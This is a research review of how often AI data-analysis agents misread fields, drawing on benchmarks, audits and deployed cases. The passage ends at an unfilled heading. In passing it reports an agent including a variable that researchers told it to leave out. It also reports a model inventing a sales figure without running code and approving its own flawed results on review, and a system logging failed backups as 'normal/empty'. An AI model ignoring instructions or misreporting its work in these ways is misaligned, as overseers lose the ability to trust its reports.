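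Misread fields account for less than 63.8% of the errors. That figure is the total for these four categories, which include many ordinary mistakes, and Hasegawa and colleagues don't break them down further. They also don't say who sorted the errors into categories.

The way they chose their questions probably lowers the number of misreadings. They discarded 550 of the 1,840 candidates because the documentation was missing or too thin to interpret the columns. They discarded another 354 as ambiguous, such as questions about "the year" when a table has separate columns for the calendar year and the fiscal year. Excluding this 49% of the candidates makes sense for a test that needs one right answer per question, but an agent is most likely to misread a field in these situations, and an analyst at work can't discard such questions.

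### Evidence that agents usually choose the right data

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* provides the best evidence that misread fields are a minor cause of errors. It introduces DataAgentBench, a benchmark of 104 questions about 17 datasets, each spread over at least two databases. Over five attempts per question, GPT-5.5 averaged 57% correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%.

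Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs and defined a set of failure types. They then had GPT-5 apply these to 196 other runs that ended in a wrong answer, with at most one run per question for each agent. To check the labels, they repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4:

| What went wrong | GPT-5's labels (%) | GPT-5.4's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and data, faulty implementation | 57 | 44 |
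| Wrong plan | 31 | 42 |
| Right plan, wrong table or column | 11 | 13 |
| No real attempt | 1 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that agents typically select the right data and then fail to plan the computation or carry it out. They attribute 90% of the wrong answers to these two causes, although GPT-5's figures in the table add up to 88%. The two models' labels differ a good deal on where planning ends and implementation begins. One of the researchers labelled 30 runs by hand and matched GPT-5 exactly on only 20. But whichever model does the labelling, wrong data is the third most common cause, far behind the other two.

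This is evidence against the idea that agents mostly go wrong because they don't understand the data. It is weaker evidence about misread fields, because choosing the right column is different from knowing what it means. In one of the runs labelled as wrong data, the agent needed each book's language, which was in the `details` column, but searched `description` and other columns instead. If an agent correctly chose a `weight` column but mistook pounds for kilograms, GPT-5 would have to label the mistake as a planning or implementation error rather than as wrong data.

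Mistakes about denominators show how arbitrary the labels can be. Suppose one book has a single rating of 5 and another has nine ratings of 3. The average rating is 3.2, but an agent that averages the two books' averages gets 4.0. The paper uses this kind of mistake as an example of a wrong plan, but its instructions to GPT-5 give dividing by the number of unique entities instead of the number of records as an example of faulty implementation. *LongDS-Bench* classifies a similar mistake, confusing a racehorse with a start, under domain reasoning.

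The agents in the 196 runs also received a description of every database and hints about how the researchers had altered the data. Without them, average accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points, so a lack of documentation can't explain most of the failures. Some individual drops were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on US federal spending records, for example, fell from 34% to zero.

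### When agents can't extract a date

DataAgentBench does include one clear failure with dates. In the main test, none of the three agents answered any of the three patent questions correctly. The dates were in sentences, in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract them with regular expressions (patterns for finding text), but no pattern they wrote covered every form. The researchers had deliberately made this harder by moving values from their own columns into running text.

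These agents probably knew which date they needed but couldn't extract it from the text, so this isn't a misread field. It can affect an answer in a similar way, though. If a pattern misses one date format, the patents that use it drop out of the count without an error message. If that format is more common in some years than in others, the result is a false trend.

An agent made a similar mistake with cancer records. Its pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so it labelled women as men. Anyone who saw only the final table might conclude that the agent had misunderstood how the field was coded.

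### How one misreading can spoil a whole session

Of the four audits, only *LongDS-Bench* mentions the meaning of fields in its categories. It has 2,225 requests across 68 long analysis sessions based on public notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45%.

The audit covers 3,207 wrong answers by all five models in a sample of the sessions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.5 to sort them into categories. One category, statistical and domain reasoning, includes misunderstanding what a field means, which population a measure covers or what a row stands for. It is broader than misread fields because it also includes purely statistical confusions, such as mistaking a percentile for a quantile.

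Three further categories cover problems that arise only in long sessions: forgetting an earlier rule, using the wrong earlier result, and building on an earlier result that was already wrong. Together, they account for 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi K2.6's, with the other models in between. The remaining 31% to 48% are ordinary errors in domain reasoning, planning, coding and following instructions. Misread fields can account for only part of this remainder.

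But this way of counting can greatly understate the damage from a misread field. Suppose an agent mistakes the thread date for the message date in its third answer, and its next nine answers reason correctly from the resulting wrong monthly counts. The audit would record one error of domain reasoning and nine inherited errors. Misread fields would make up 10% of the errors, even though a single misreading caused all ten.

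Inherited errors were the largest category. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session. The models also took about 4.3 fewer steps per request by the late stages, which the researchers suggest makes early mistakes harder to detect. For a company that keeps one analysis going for weeks, the share of sessions that contain a misread field may matter more than the share of answers that do, but nobody in this audit counted those sessions.

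Codex's labels were fairly reliable. Three people sorted 200 of the errors without seeing its choices and agreed with it on 81.5%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75. A score that weights rare and common categories equally was lower, at 0.62 out of 1, so the figures for the rarer kinds of error are less reliable.

### Asking models what the columns mean

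Researchers can ask an agent what it believes about the data before it answers any questions, rather than guess from a wrong answer. *Walk Before You Run* (Yuan, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 spreadsheet tasks from an existing test, DSBench, and with a workbook from a real vitamin D study. Before they were asked about the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to describe each file in a fixed format, including its tables, the role and data type of each column, and the links between tables. A program then compared these descriptions with reference versions.

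The models had most trouble with the structure of the workbooks and the relations between tables, and less with surface reading of tables and columns. For example, one file held bonus points for pairs of football teams in a grid with teams along both sides. GPT-5.4 described the ordinary tables correctly but didn't recognise the grid as a table of pairs. In a workbook about vehicle depots, Claude found only one of the five links between tables.

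That fits DataAgentBench's finding that agents can usually locate the right column, but the scoring can also miss whether a model understands what the column contains. The program counts a column as identified if the model scores at least 55%, and the column's name is worth 70% of the score while its role is worth 10%. A model could therefore get credit for finding the weight column without knowing whether the weights are in pounds.

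One error in the study is clearly a misreading. A question about a company's financial model depended on its earnings before interest and tax. Accountants normally subtract depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment and other assets, to get this figure. In this workbook, the operating costs already included depreciation, but GPT-5.4 still subtracted it separately and chose the wrong answer. It made this mistake even when it had the reference description of the workbook. GPT's agent mode answered the question correctly.

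Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a better description led to better answers. Each model answered the questions with the files alone, with its own description added, and with the reference description added. They report these scores for two of the harder tasks:

| Model and task | Files alone | With its own description | With the reference description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, financial model | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
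| Claude Opus 4.6, vehicle depots | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, vehicle depots | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

In principle, this is a better way to find causes than sorting errors afterwards. If an error disappears when the model is given a correct account of the data, misunderstanding the data was probably part of the cause. By that measure, misunderstanding the data contributed to two of GPT-5.4's five errors on the financial model.

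The numbers are too small to generalise from, and some of the improvements had other causes. Using its own description, Claude still got two questions wrong, but it had computed the right amounts and matched them to the wrong multiple-choice letters. Gemini did worse with the reference description than with its own, possibly because writing one had made it look at the workbook more closely. The descriptions also cover much more than the meaning of individual fields.

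### The range for misread fields

None of these studies counts errors about units, time zones or the meaning of dates separately. DataGovBench includes day-first dates in its transformation errors (23.2%), and *LongDS-Bench* mentions scale and time windows only as examples within a larger category. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) labels tasks instead of errors, listing the skills that each of 344 tasks requires, such as handling missing data. A task requires 23.5 skills on average, so a failure alone doesn't show which skill the AI lacked.

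These are the closest figures from the four audits:

| Audit | Model | Errors sorted | Who sorted them | Closest category | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 207 | not stated | misapplied data dictionary | 3.9% |
| *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 196 | GPT-5, then GPT-5.4 | wrong table or column | 11–13% |
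| *LongDS-Bench* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 | 3,207 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | all ordinary errors together | 31–48% |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 405 | not stated | wrong scope or selection | 42.2% |

Misread fields plausibly cause between 4% and 40% of wrong answers in tests like these. As a share of all answers, that is about 2% (8 of DataGovBench's 414) to 16% (171 of Yan and colleagues' 1,054). The low end counts only cases in which an agent misapplied a data dictionary it had. The high end counts every error of scope or selection as a misreading, which can't be true. Neither end is a strict limit, because some misreadings are in other categories and each audit used different models and questions.

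For questions with good documentation and one clear answer, the share is probably closer to the low end, because the two narrowest categories fall there. There is less reason to expect a low share with a company's own tables, where many fields have no documentation and nobody has removed the ambiguous questions.

The share can also rise while agents get better. Suppose an agent gives 40 wrong answers in 100, and misread fields cause 4 of them, or 10%. If a new version misreads fields just as often but makes only a third as many other errors, it gives 16 wrong answers and the share rises to 25%. Something similar happened in *Fail Loudly*, where Yan and colleagues compared DS-STAR with their own checking runtime, RADAR (unrelated to the RADAR benchmark). Errors of scope or selection fell slightly, from 17.6% of deliveries with DS-STAR to 15.6% with RADAR. Other errors fell much more, so the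 share of silent errors that involved scope or selection rose from 42% to 56%.

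## What happens in real research and business data?

In research and business, unlike in a benchmark, an agent's answer often goes into a statistical model, a report or a decision. The harm from a misread field therefore depends on how people use the answer.

### An income nobody reported

Next Steps is a survey that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Before researchers can analyse it, they have to merge several rounds of answers that often use different codes for the same thing. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave this job to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are small enough to run on a good personal computer. Each model attempted each of 20 tasks three times, covering 102 variables in total. The models received detailed instructions and the label and codes for every field. The researchers then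 compared the models' output cell by cell with a version that human experts had prepared.

One model never produced usable output. Of the others, Gemma 4 31B got the most variables right (85.9%) and Ministral 3 14B got the fewest (52.6%).

Ethnicity was one of the easier tasks, although the categories differed between rounds. The seven models succeeded in 20 of 21 attempts. Gemma used the category labels from earlier rounds, while the experts had chosen the more general ones from later rounds. Both versions still gave the same results when the researchers compared White and Black African participants.

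To see what the errors did to actual findings, Nixon and colleagues ran the same simple regressions on the experts' data and on the data from the best and worst models. Each regression compares two groups, so its coefficient is just the difference between their averages. These are the differences in income at age 32, in pounds, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Groups compared | Experts' data | Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
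|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black African | 54.2 (-6.04 to 114) | 54.2 (-6.04 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19 and other | -38.6 (-64.2 to -12.2) | -38.6 (-64.2 to -12.2) | 10.6 (-14.8 to 36.0) |
| Male and female | 46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | 46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | 38.0 (17.1 to 58.9) |

A researcher using the experts' data could not rule out an ethnic income gap of zero, but one using Ministral's data would report a clear gap, three times as large as the estimate from the experts' data. The researcher using Ministral's data would also no longer find a clear difference linked to paid work at 19, because that estimate changes sign and its interval includes zero.

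An error in the income field caused this. When the income question did not apply to someone, the correct code was -1, but Ministral wrote 1, so the analysis treated these people as if they had reported an income. Ministral's ethnicity variable was not the cause, because it gave exactly the experts' result when the outcome was body mass index.

A mistake like this can create a false income gap between groups that have the same average income. Suppose two groups both average £500, and the false code gives an income of £20 to 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. The calculated averages become £452 and £356, a gap of £96. If the false code affected 10% of both groups, there would be no gap.

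Nixon and colleagues call the error a recoding bug, but it's unclear from the data whether Ministral misunderstood the code or wrote the wrong number by accident. The script ran without a warning, and scoring each variable separately may not catch such errors either. Ministral passed the income task in two of three attempts, and the pass mark allowed up to 5% of the values in a categorical field to be wrong.

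Missing-value codes caused many of the other errors too. When the researchers left missing values out of the comparison, 80.5% of the variables Ministral produced were correct, up from 55.1%. For Gemma, the share rose from 86.2% to 94.4%.

The models also did much better on fields that mean roughly the same thing everywhere. They completed the fields for sex and body mass index in 20 of 21 attempts each, but household income in only 6, the participants' own education in 3 and housing tenure in none. The harder fields had codes specific to this survey, but they also needed longer scripts, so unfamiliar meanings explain only part of the difference.

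### Codes that the original study didn't explain

Stronger agents had a related problem with another survey. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 published coefficients on immigration and support for social policy. In the 1996 survey data, a household income of 999,996 means the person gave no answer. The survey also coded education differently in 1996 and 2006. Neither the published paper nor its supplement explains how the original researchers handled these codes, so the agents had to work it out.

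The agents' choices differed from run to run. These differences, together with two other undocumented choices about self-employment and the comparison country, changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents for each outcome. The agents almost never matched the published numbers exactly when they had only a description of the methods. But Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 68.6% of the coefficients, and Codex for 77.8%. With the full model specification, both exceeded 91%. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the gaps in the documentation more than the agents, and call the different readings defensible. These figures therefore measure how much an unexplained code can change a result and don't count misread fields.

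### Two times for one scan

Hospital records often hold both an event date and a record date. In MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records for research, `charttime` is when a test took place and `storetime` is when staff could read the result. *EarlyDx* (2026) uses these records to test whether a model can predict a patient's diagnoses at the moment the emergency department decides to admit them. If the researchers select data by `charttime`, the model may be given a scan report that doctors didn't have yet.

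The researchers measured this effect by switching to `storetime` for laboratory results and radiology reports. The switch removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results, and changed the model's predictions for 11.7% of hospital visits. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were correct with the share of the correct diagnoses it found, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. That was still much higher than the 0.385 scored by the best model without special training. Confusing the two times would therefore have exaggerated the model's accuracy without changing which model ranked first. The researchers made the switch deliberately, so the result does not measure how often an agent would confuse the two times.

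An agent can also count the wrong patients if it gets the order of events wrong. *EHR-Complex* (2026), another test on health records, includes a question about patients who had a particular diagnosis during their first hospital stay and microbiology tests during their second. An agent lined up the stays incorrectly and reported 771 patients, which was too many.

### Errors that took an expert to find

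*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent through a whole clinical study, from the research question to the written conclusions. The data cover 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The researchers did 27 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nine runs, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the other nine it followed a plan the researchers supplied.

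The early stages went well. The questions made clinical sense, and all nine of the agent's plans chose suitable statistical methods. The 17 analyses that finished gave almost identical estimates of the median time to each outcome. For example, their estimates of the median time for eyes to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart) ranged from 2.03 to 2.04 years.

The agent made errors when deciding which eyes to include and what the numbers stood for. In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, it analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because it used a rule like "greater than" where the original study used "greater than or equal to", which dropped 184 eyes at the boundary. With two of the three versions of Claude that the researchers used, the agent made this mistake in all six runs, so repeating the analysis with those versions would only have made the wrong number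 look more reliable.

Five runs also measured starting vision in an unusual unit. The original study found a hazard ratio of 1.434 for every five letters, so an eye that started five letters better reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate. The agent reported 1.075 for every single letter. The two figures agree, because

$$1.075^5 \approx 1.44.$$

But doctors normally use steps of five letters. Anyone who assumed 1.075 referred to five letters would conclude that starting vision hardly mattered. The agent could pass this misreading on to its reader even if its arithmetic were correct.

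The number of injections caused a different problem because it grows during treatment, unlike a fixed trait such as a patient's sex. In their plan, the researchers told the agent to leave it out of the model and explained why, but the agent often included it anyway. In three runs, this lowered the hazard ratio for baseline vision to between 1.22 and 1.26.

In one run, the agent wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically" linked to keeping good vision for a shorter time. This error came from faulty code rather than a misread field, but it shows how easily an agent can explain away a suspicious result. A clinician might have questioned the conclusion. The missing 184 eyes would have been much harder to spot, because 5,794 is a plausible number.

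The researchers found these errors by comparing the agent's output with the published results and then reading its code. The reviewer had six years of experience in clinical data analysis, and the person who did the original analysis confirmed the findings. Few people who use a data agent have a correct answer to compare with. But the study tested one agent on one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere.

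### Deliveries that seemed to get faster

Business data can mislead an agent in similar ways. For KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a data scientist gave two versions of GPT-5.6 small practice files from job-interview questions in September 2026. One file listed 40 orders, with the dates the company received, shipped and delivered each one. Asked for the average delivery time, GPT-5.6 Terra counted from the shipping date and answered 2.6 days. The customer's average wait, counted from the order date, was 6.09 days. "Delivery time" can mean either, but the one-line answer left out which dates Terra had used.

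Terra also said that shipping was getting faster. The file ended on January 21, and these were the figures by the week of the order:

| Week | Average days from shipping to delivery | Orders not yet delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 of 15 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 8 of 15 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 7 of 10 |

A blank delivery date meant the order hadn't arrived yet. In week 3, only the quickest deliveries had dates, so the average covered three fast orders and left out seven slower ones. The same right truncation made the forum appear to collapse, but here the missing records made deliveries look faster. GPT-5.6 Luna identified the problem in a separate run without a hint.

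A second file had a `sales` column with no unit. The total for the Asia-Pacific region was 3,675.49, but the model reported it as "$3.68M", adding a currency and making the figure a thousand times larger. The model had not executed any code in that run, so the error was partly an invented number and partly a misread field.

The data scientist then asked the model to review the delivery answers in a new session. The model corrected a wrong count of orders, from 50 to 40, but approved the 2.6-day figure and the supposed speed-up, even though it had just counted the 18 undelivered orders that explained the false trend. These are a few runs on teaching data, so they only illustrate how a review can fail.

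### A number that changed overnight

Users may not notice which field an assistant has chosen, or that the choice has changed. Windsor.ai sells software that connects AI assistants to marketing data, and it logs which fields the assistants request. Through this software, an assistant can ask Google Analytics for `users`, `active_users` or `totalusers`. The first two return the same number, but `totalusers` is a wider count. Windsor.ai's article *The Day the GA4 User Metric in ChatGPT and Codex Requests Changed* (2026) reports that between August 13 and 14, 2026, the number of marketing teams whose ChatGPT or Codex queries requested `totalusers` fell from 75 to 35, while the number requesting `active_users` rose from 69 to 99. Requests from Claude showed no such change.

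On Windsor.ai's own website, `totalusers` was 13.5% to 18.0% higher than `active_users` each day that month. If a team with a similar site had a daily report that switched from `totalusers` to `active_users`, its user count would have dropped by 11.9% to 15.3% overnight, even if its traffic hadn't changed. Both counts are valid, but comparing one with the other would lead to a false conclusion. Windsor.ai has a stake in the subject. Its logs show that the switch happened, but they don't include the teams' questions or reports, so they don't show whether it misled anyone.

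OpenAI's in-house agent handled a similar situation correctly. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an employee asked the agent why use of a ChatGPT feature had dipped in December. The agent explained that a logging fault had begun on November 13, 2025, so the data undercounted usage. It could search the company's messages and documents, where such faults are on record.

### Misreadings in deployed systems

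In June 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool that the US Department of Government Efficiency used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the tool, used older OpenAI models to extract each contract's "total contract value". Some contracts contained several dollar amounts, and the tool returned the wrong one. ProPublica analyzed the tool's instructions and found that in other cases the tool had an outdated version of the contract, which made the value look too large.

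The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica describes these amounts as hallucinated and doesn't trace where the $34 million came from, so the error may not have come from misreading a data field.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. But the tool's assessments mostly depended on whether a contract directly supported patient care or whether VA staff could do the work. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the contract values. The reporting therefore documents misread amounts in a real government review, but it doesn't show that any of them led to a cancellation.

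Officials told NBC News about a simpler misreading at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An AI tool meant to identify recruits with law enforcement experience flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers. The tool sorted text rather than analysing tables, but it made the same basic mistake of misinterpreting a correct entry.

An empty result can mean either that there is no data or that the tool couldn't read it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. In one, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The diagnostic tools didn't have permission to inspect the drive and returned nothing, which the system recorded as "normal/empty".

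People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of these failures, while its 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. This difference is partly due to how Wu chose the cases, since he included only failures that the automated checks had missed at first. The collection also can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet, and the same is true of published cases. The VA and ICE errors are known because people with inside knowledge spoke to reporters or gave them documents, and nobody has counted the analyses in which a similar mistake went unnoticed.

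## Does documenting the fields prevent misreading?

Many misreadings seem to happen because nobody told the agent what the field meant. An agent can't tell from the number 7777 alone that a person refused to give their weight, or from the name `date` alone that a column holds the day a thread opened. If that is the only cause, a written description of the fields should prevent most of these mistakes.

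Documenting the fields may not prevent misreading. Extra documentation had mixed effects in DiscRun-Bench, and the agent in DataGovBench sometimes misapplied a data dictionary it had. A more direct test is to give the same models the same questions with and without a description of the fields.

### One retail database, with and without a description

Some companies maintain a semantic layer, a description of their measures, conventions and definitions. Michael Rumiantsau and Ivan Fokeev tested one in April 2026 for *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. Both work for Cube, which sells semantic layers.

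The researchers used Contoso, a Microsoft sample database with 25 tables about a retailer whose sales run from 2007 to 2009. They wrote 100 questions, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. Three models answered each question both with the schema alone and with the schema plus a description that an analyst had written by hand. The paper describes this as a 4 KB document but also gives its length as 8,969 characters. The description covered which table to use for which kind of question, how to calculate measures such as the return rate, and how particular columns were coded.

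The model had one attempt at writing a query and couldn't look at the data or the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each result with that of a reference query. One reference query needed too much memory to run, which left 99 questions:

| Model | Correct with schema only | Correct with description | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 (50.5%) | 67 (67.7%) | 22 | 5 |
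| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 (46.5%) | 68 (68.7%) | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 (45.5%) | 68 (68.7%) | 27 | 4 |

The overall gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≤ 0.0015 for each model). The differences between the models were small enough to be chance both with and without the description, so on this test having the description, a few pages of notes, mattered more than the choice among the three models. Each model also got 4 to 8 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the description. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions are probably random.

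### What the description corrected

One Contoso table records the stock of each product in each store every day. Given only the schema, the models often added up the stock from every date, as if each day's stock were new. The table covers 1,096 days, so their totals were about 1,000 times too large. Adding a description with an instruction to use the latest date for each product and store corrected the answers to nearly every question of this kind.

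Another example is the column `PromotionKey`, where 1 means "no discount". Without this information, a model will treat every full-price sale as part of a promotion. Suppose 20 of 100 sales had a discount of $10 and the other 80 had none. The average discount on promotional sales is $10, but a model that includes the 80 sales coded 1 will report $2.

The models also misinterpreted "last quarter". They counted back from the day of the test, but the data end on December 31, 2009, so their queries found no sales. The description fixed this by defining that date as the "current" one. This mistake was about the question, not a field, and an empty result is easier to notice than a wrong total. An agent that rechecks its query after getting zero rows, as OpenAI's does, might have recovered without the description.

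The gain of 17 to 23 percentage points therefore includes corrections involving misread fields, formulas such as gross margin, and conventions such as using the online sales table when someone asks about "sales". Rumiantsau and Fokeev don't report how many corrections were of each kind. They also deliberately included questions that depend on the database's conventions, so the gain would probably be smaller on a random sample of a company's questions.

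### The errors that remained

Even with the description, each model got 31 or 32 of the 99 questions wrong. A few questions were ambiguous, but Rumiantsau and Fokeev found that the failures were concentrated in questions that needed percentiles, correlations, standard deviations or queries with many steps. DataAgentBench similarly found that agents often have the right data but fail to plan or carry out the computation, which can happen even when a model understands the fields correctly.

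Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that a longer description could fix all of these failures, for example by defining each percentile as a named measure, but they didn't test this. A longer description would probably help with measures that people request often, but nobody can define every calculation in advance.

### Tests that didn't involve a semantic-layer company

*Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (Fitch and Kurtz, 2026) describes a similar comparison at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, which has no such product to sell. The data describe about 2,000 brain-scanning experiments. Each field has a readable name and a comment. The comment for handedness, for example, lists the possible values as right, left, ambidextrous and unknown. The researchers tested eight models small enough to run on the institute's own computers.

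With the comments, the best model answered 12 of 21 questions correctly in SQL (57%). Without them, the best score was 9 of 21 (43%). In SPARQL, a query language for networks of linked facts, removing the comments lowered the best score from 100% to 81%. These are differences of only three or four questions, too few to estimate the size of the effect well, but the direction is the same as in Cube's experiment. Fitch and Kurtz had also refined the descriptions, instructions and questions together, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the system would do on new questions.

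A much larger test suggests that a description often isn't enough. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 1,066 questions from the logs of a single enterprise, on subjects such as finance and human resources. The best system, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, got 6.8% right when given only the questions and schema, 15.9% when also given a document about the company's rules, and 21.4% when that document was replaced with only the rules relevant to each question. All eight systems improved at each step.

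On a sample of 212 questions, the researchers also asked human experts to write the queries:

| Material provided | Experts correct (%) | Claude Code correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 33.5 | 6.1 |
| With the full document | 46.2 | 14.6 |
| With only the relevant rules | 84.0 | 20.3 |

The last row is strong evidence that missing information is not the whole problem. The experts could answer most questions once they had the right rules, but the agent still failed on about four in five. The reference queries are long, so many of its failures may come from difficulty writing such long queries. But in 982 wrong answers from another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, the most common error (54.6%) was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition, a wrong code or a condition on the wrong column. Some of those errors probably come from misreading fields.

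### Documentation for software

Documentation made a larger difference in astrophysics. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested an agent called CMBAgent on 14 calculations with CAMB, a program that models the radiation left over from the early universe. They ran each task ten times and scored the agent from 0 to 1 for using the right settings and producing the right curve.

The agent averaged 0.85 when it could search CAMB's documentation and 0.15 when it could not. In about 47% of the runs without documentation, the code ran and used mostly correct settings but produced the wrong curve. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored about 0 without documentation, but this comparison is less fair because it had only one attempt to write the code and lacked the agent's other tools.

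The manual described software, not data, so the result doesn't measure how well a data dictionary prevents misreading. But one of the remaining failures is similar to misreading a data field. On a task where the documentation didn't specify the unit convention, the agent usually left out a setting and got values wrong by a factor of about 100,000. It averaged 0.09 on that task despite having the manual.

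### Descriptions that are wrong or outdated

An agent that relies on documentation will also rely on any errors in it. BIRD, the set of database questions that Dutta and Moharir used, comes with short hints about what the data mean. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite audits that found roughly 7% to 10% of these hints missing or incorrect.

Descriptions also become outdated. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an agent that uses a semantic layer to answer questions about 30 databases. They replaced all table and column names with codes such as `c_06e4c`, but left old names in 213 of the 2,312 descriptions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent's success rate fell from 80.0% to 69.1%, compared with 79.0% when the researchers also updated the descriptions. They attribute about half of the loss to queries that used old names from the outdated descriptions.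 The number of tasks lost to incorrectly formatted tool requests also rose, from 5.0 to 12.3 per run.

A query that uses an old column name normally fails with an error message, so the agent has a chance to correct it. An outdated description is more dangerous because the query still runs. If a company switches its `weight` column from pounds to kilograms and forgets to update the description, the agent will read kilograms as pounds and every weight total will be wrong.

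Companies could have a language model write the descriptions, but the model can also misread a field and put the error in the documentation. *DBAutoDoc* (2026), which introduces a tool that writes such descriptions, lists invented content as a risk that the tool cannot eliminate and recommends that experts review the descriptions in safety-critical work.

### Descriptions that nobody reads

In Cube's experiment, the model received the description with every question, but an agent at work usually has to decide to open the file that contains it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 sessions with coding agents and found that they turned to documentation first in only 5.4% of 2,034 cases where something had gone wrong. Those agents were writing software, and a misread data field usually doesn't produce a failure that would prompt an agent to look anything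 up. In the same study, 60.5% of the agents' use of documentation involved instruction files and their own working notes, which suggests that a warning about a field is more likely to reach an agent there than in a reference manual.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev also briefly mention that an agent that had to find equivalent information with tools did no better on their questions than a model with only the schema. They don't give details, so it's hard to know whether the agent failed to look for the information or failed to use it.

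Telling agents to read everything helps only partly. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to convert recordings from eight studies of mouse brains into a common format. The agents had each study's data, code, paper and methods text. In early runs, they often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. The researchers therefore required the agents to read the materials, record what they found in a worksheet and compare independent sources before writing the conversion code.

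Even then, only 11 of 48 runs passed every automatic check of the results. This understates the agents' success, since some runs failed because the agent made a different but reasonable choice. But when the researchers reviewed individual decisions, they still found errors from unverified assumptions about what the data meant, some based on confusing variable names. Newer models and a revised prompt improved the scores but did not eliminate such errors.

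Longer documentation can also reduce accuracy. In the enterprise test, the full document slightly lowered average accuracy on human resources questions. *MCI-SQL* (2026) tested which column details help a model write queries. Typical patterns and ranges of values helped most, while adding details such as the number of rows and blanks lowered accuracy. A range also helps reveal a misreading, since adult weights that run from 45 to 150 are probably not in pounds.

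### Meanings that nobody wrote down

A field description omits any distinction that its writer didn't think to record. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, gives an example from US health insurance. A user asked for the hospital readmission rate among members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare. The plan appeared as `MedicareAdvantage` in one of two databases and as `Advantage` in the other. When the agent combined the data, it used the broader category "Medicare", which also included people in Original Medicare. The resulting rate looked plausible, and a clinical reviewer didn't notice the mistake until days later.

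Both databases correctly separated the two plans, but nobody had documented how one database's categories matched the other's. Thoughtworks doesn't name the organisation or report how far off the rate was, so the case shows only how such an error can happen.

Even a detailed semantic layer can omit something as small as the format of a label. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system that gives a model approved definitions and checks its queries against them. A user asked for profit in the fourth quarter of 2025. The model searched for `Q4 2025`, but the column stored the quarter as `2025-Q4`, so the query returned nothing. The query had passed every check because no rule covered the format of quarter labels. Pillai then added an instruction to select periods by their dates instead of their labels, and the system answered correctly.

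Sometimes a field's missing meaning is in the code that produced or analysed the data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that the original researchers' archived analysis script settled how to handle the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the immigration survey, along with three other undocumented choices. Zhang and Branson recommend that scientists publish working analysis code with their data, since it shows how they interpreted each field.

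### Definitions that software enforces

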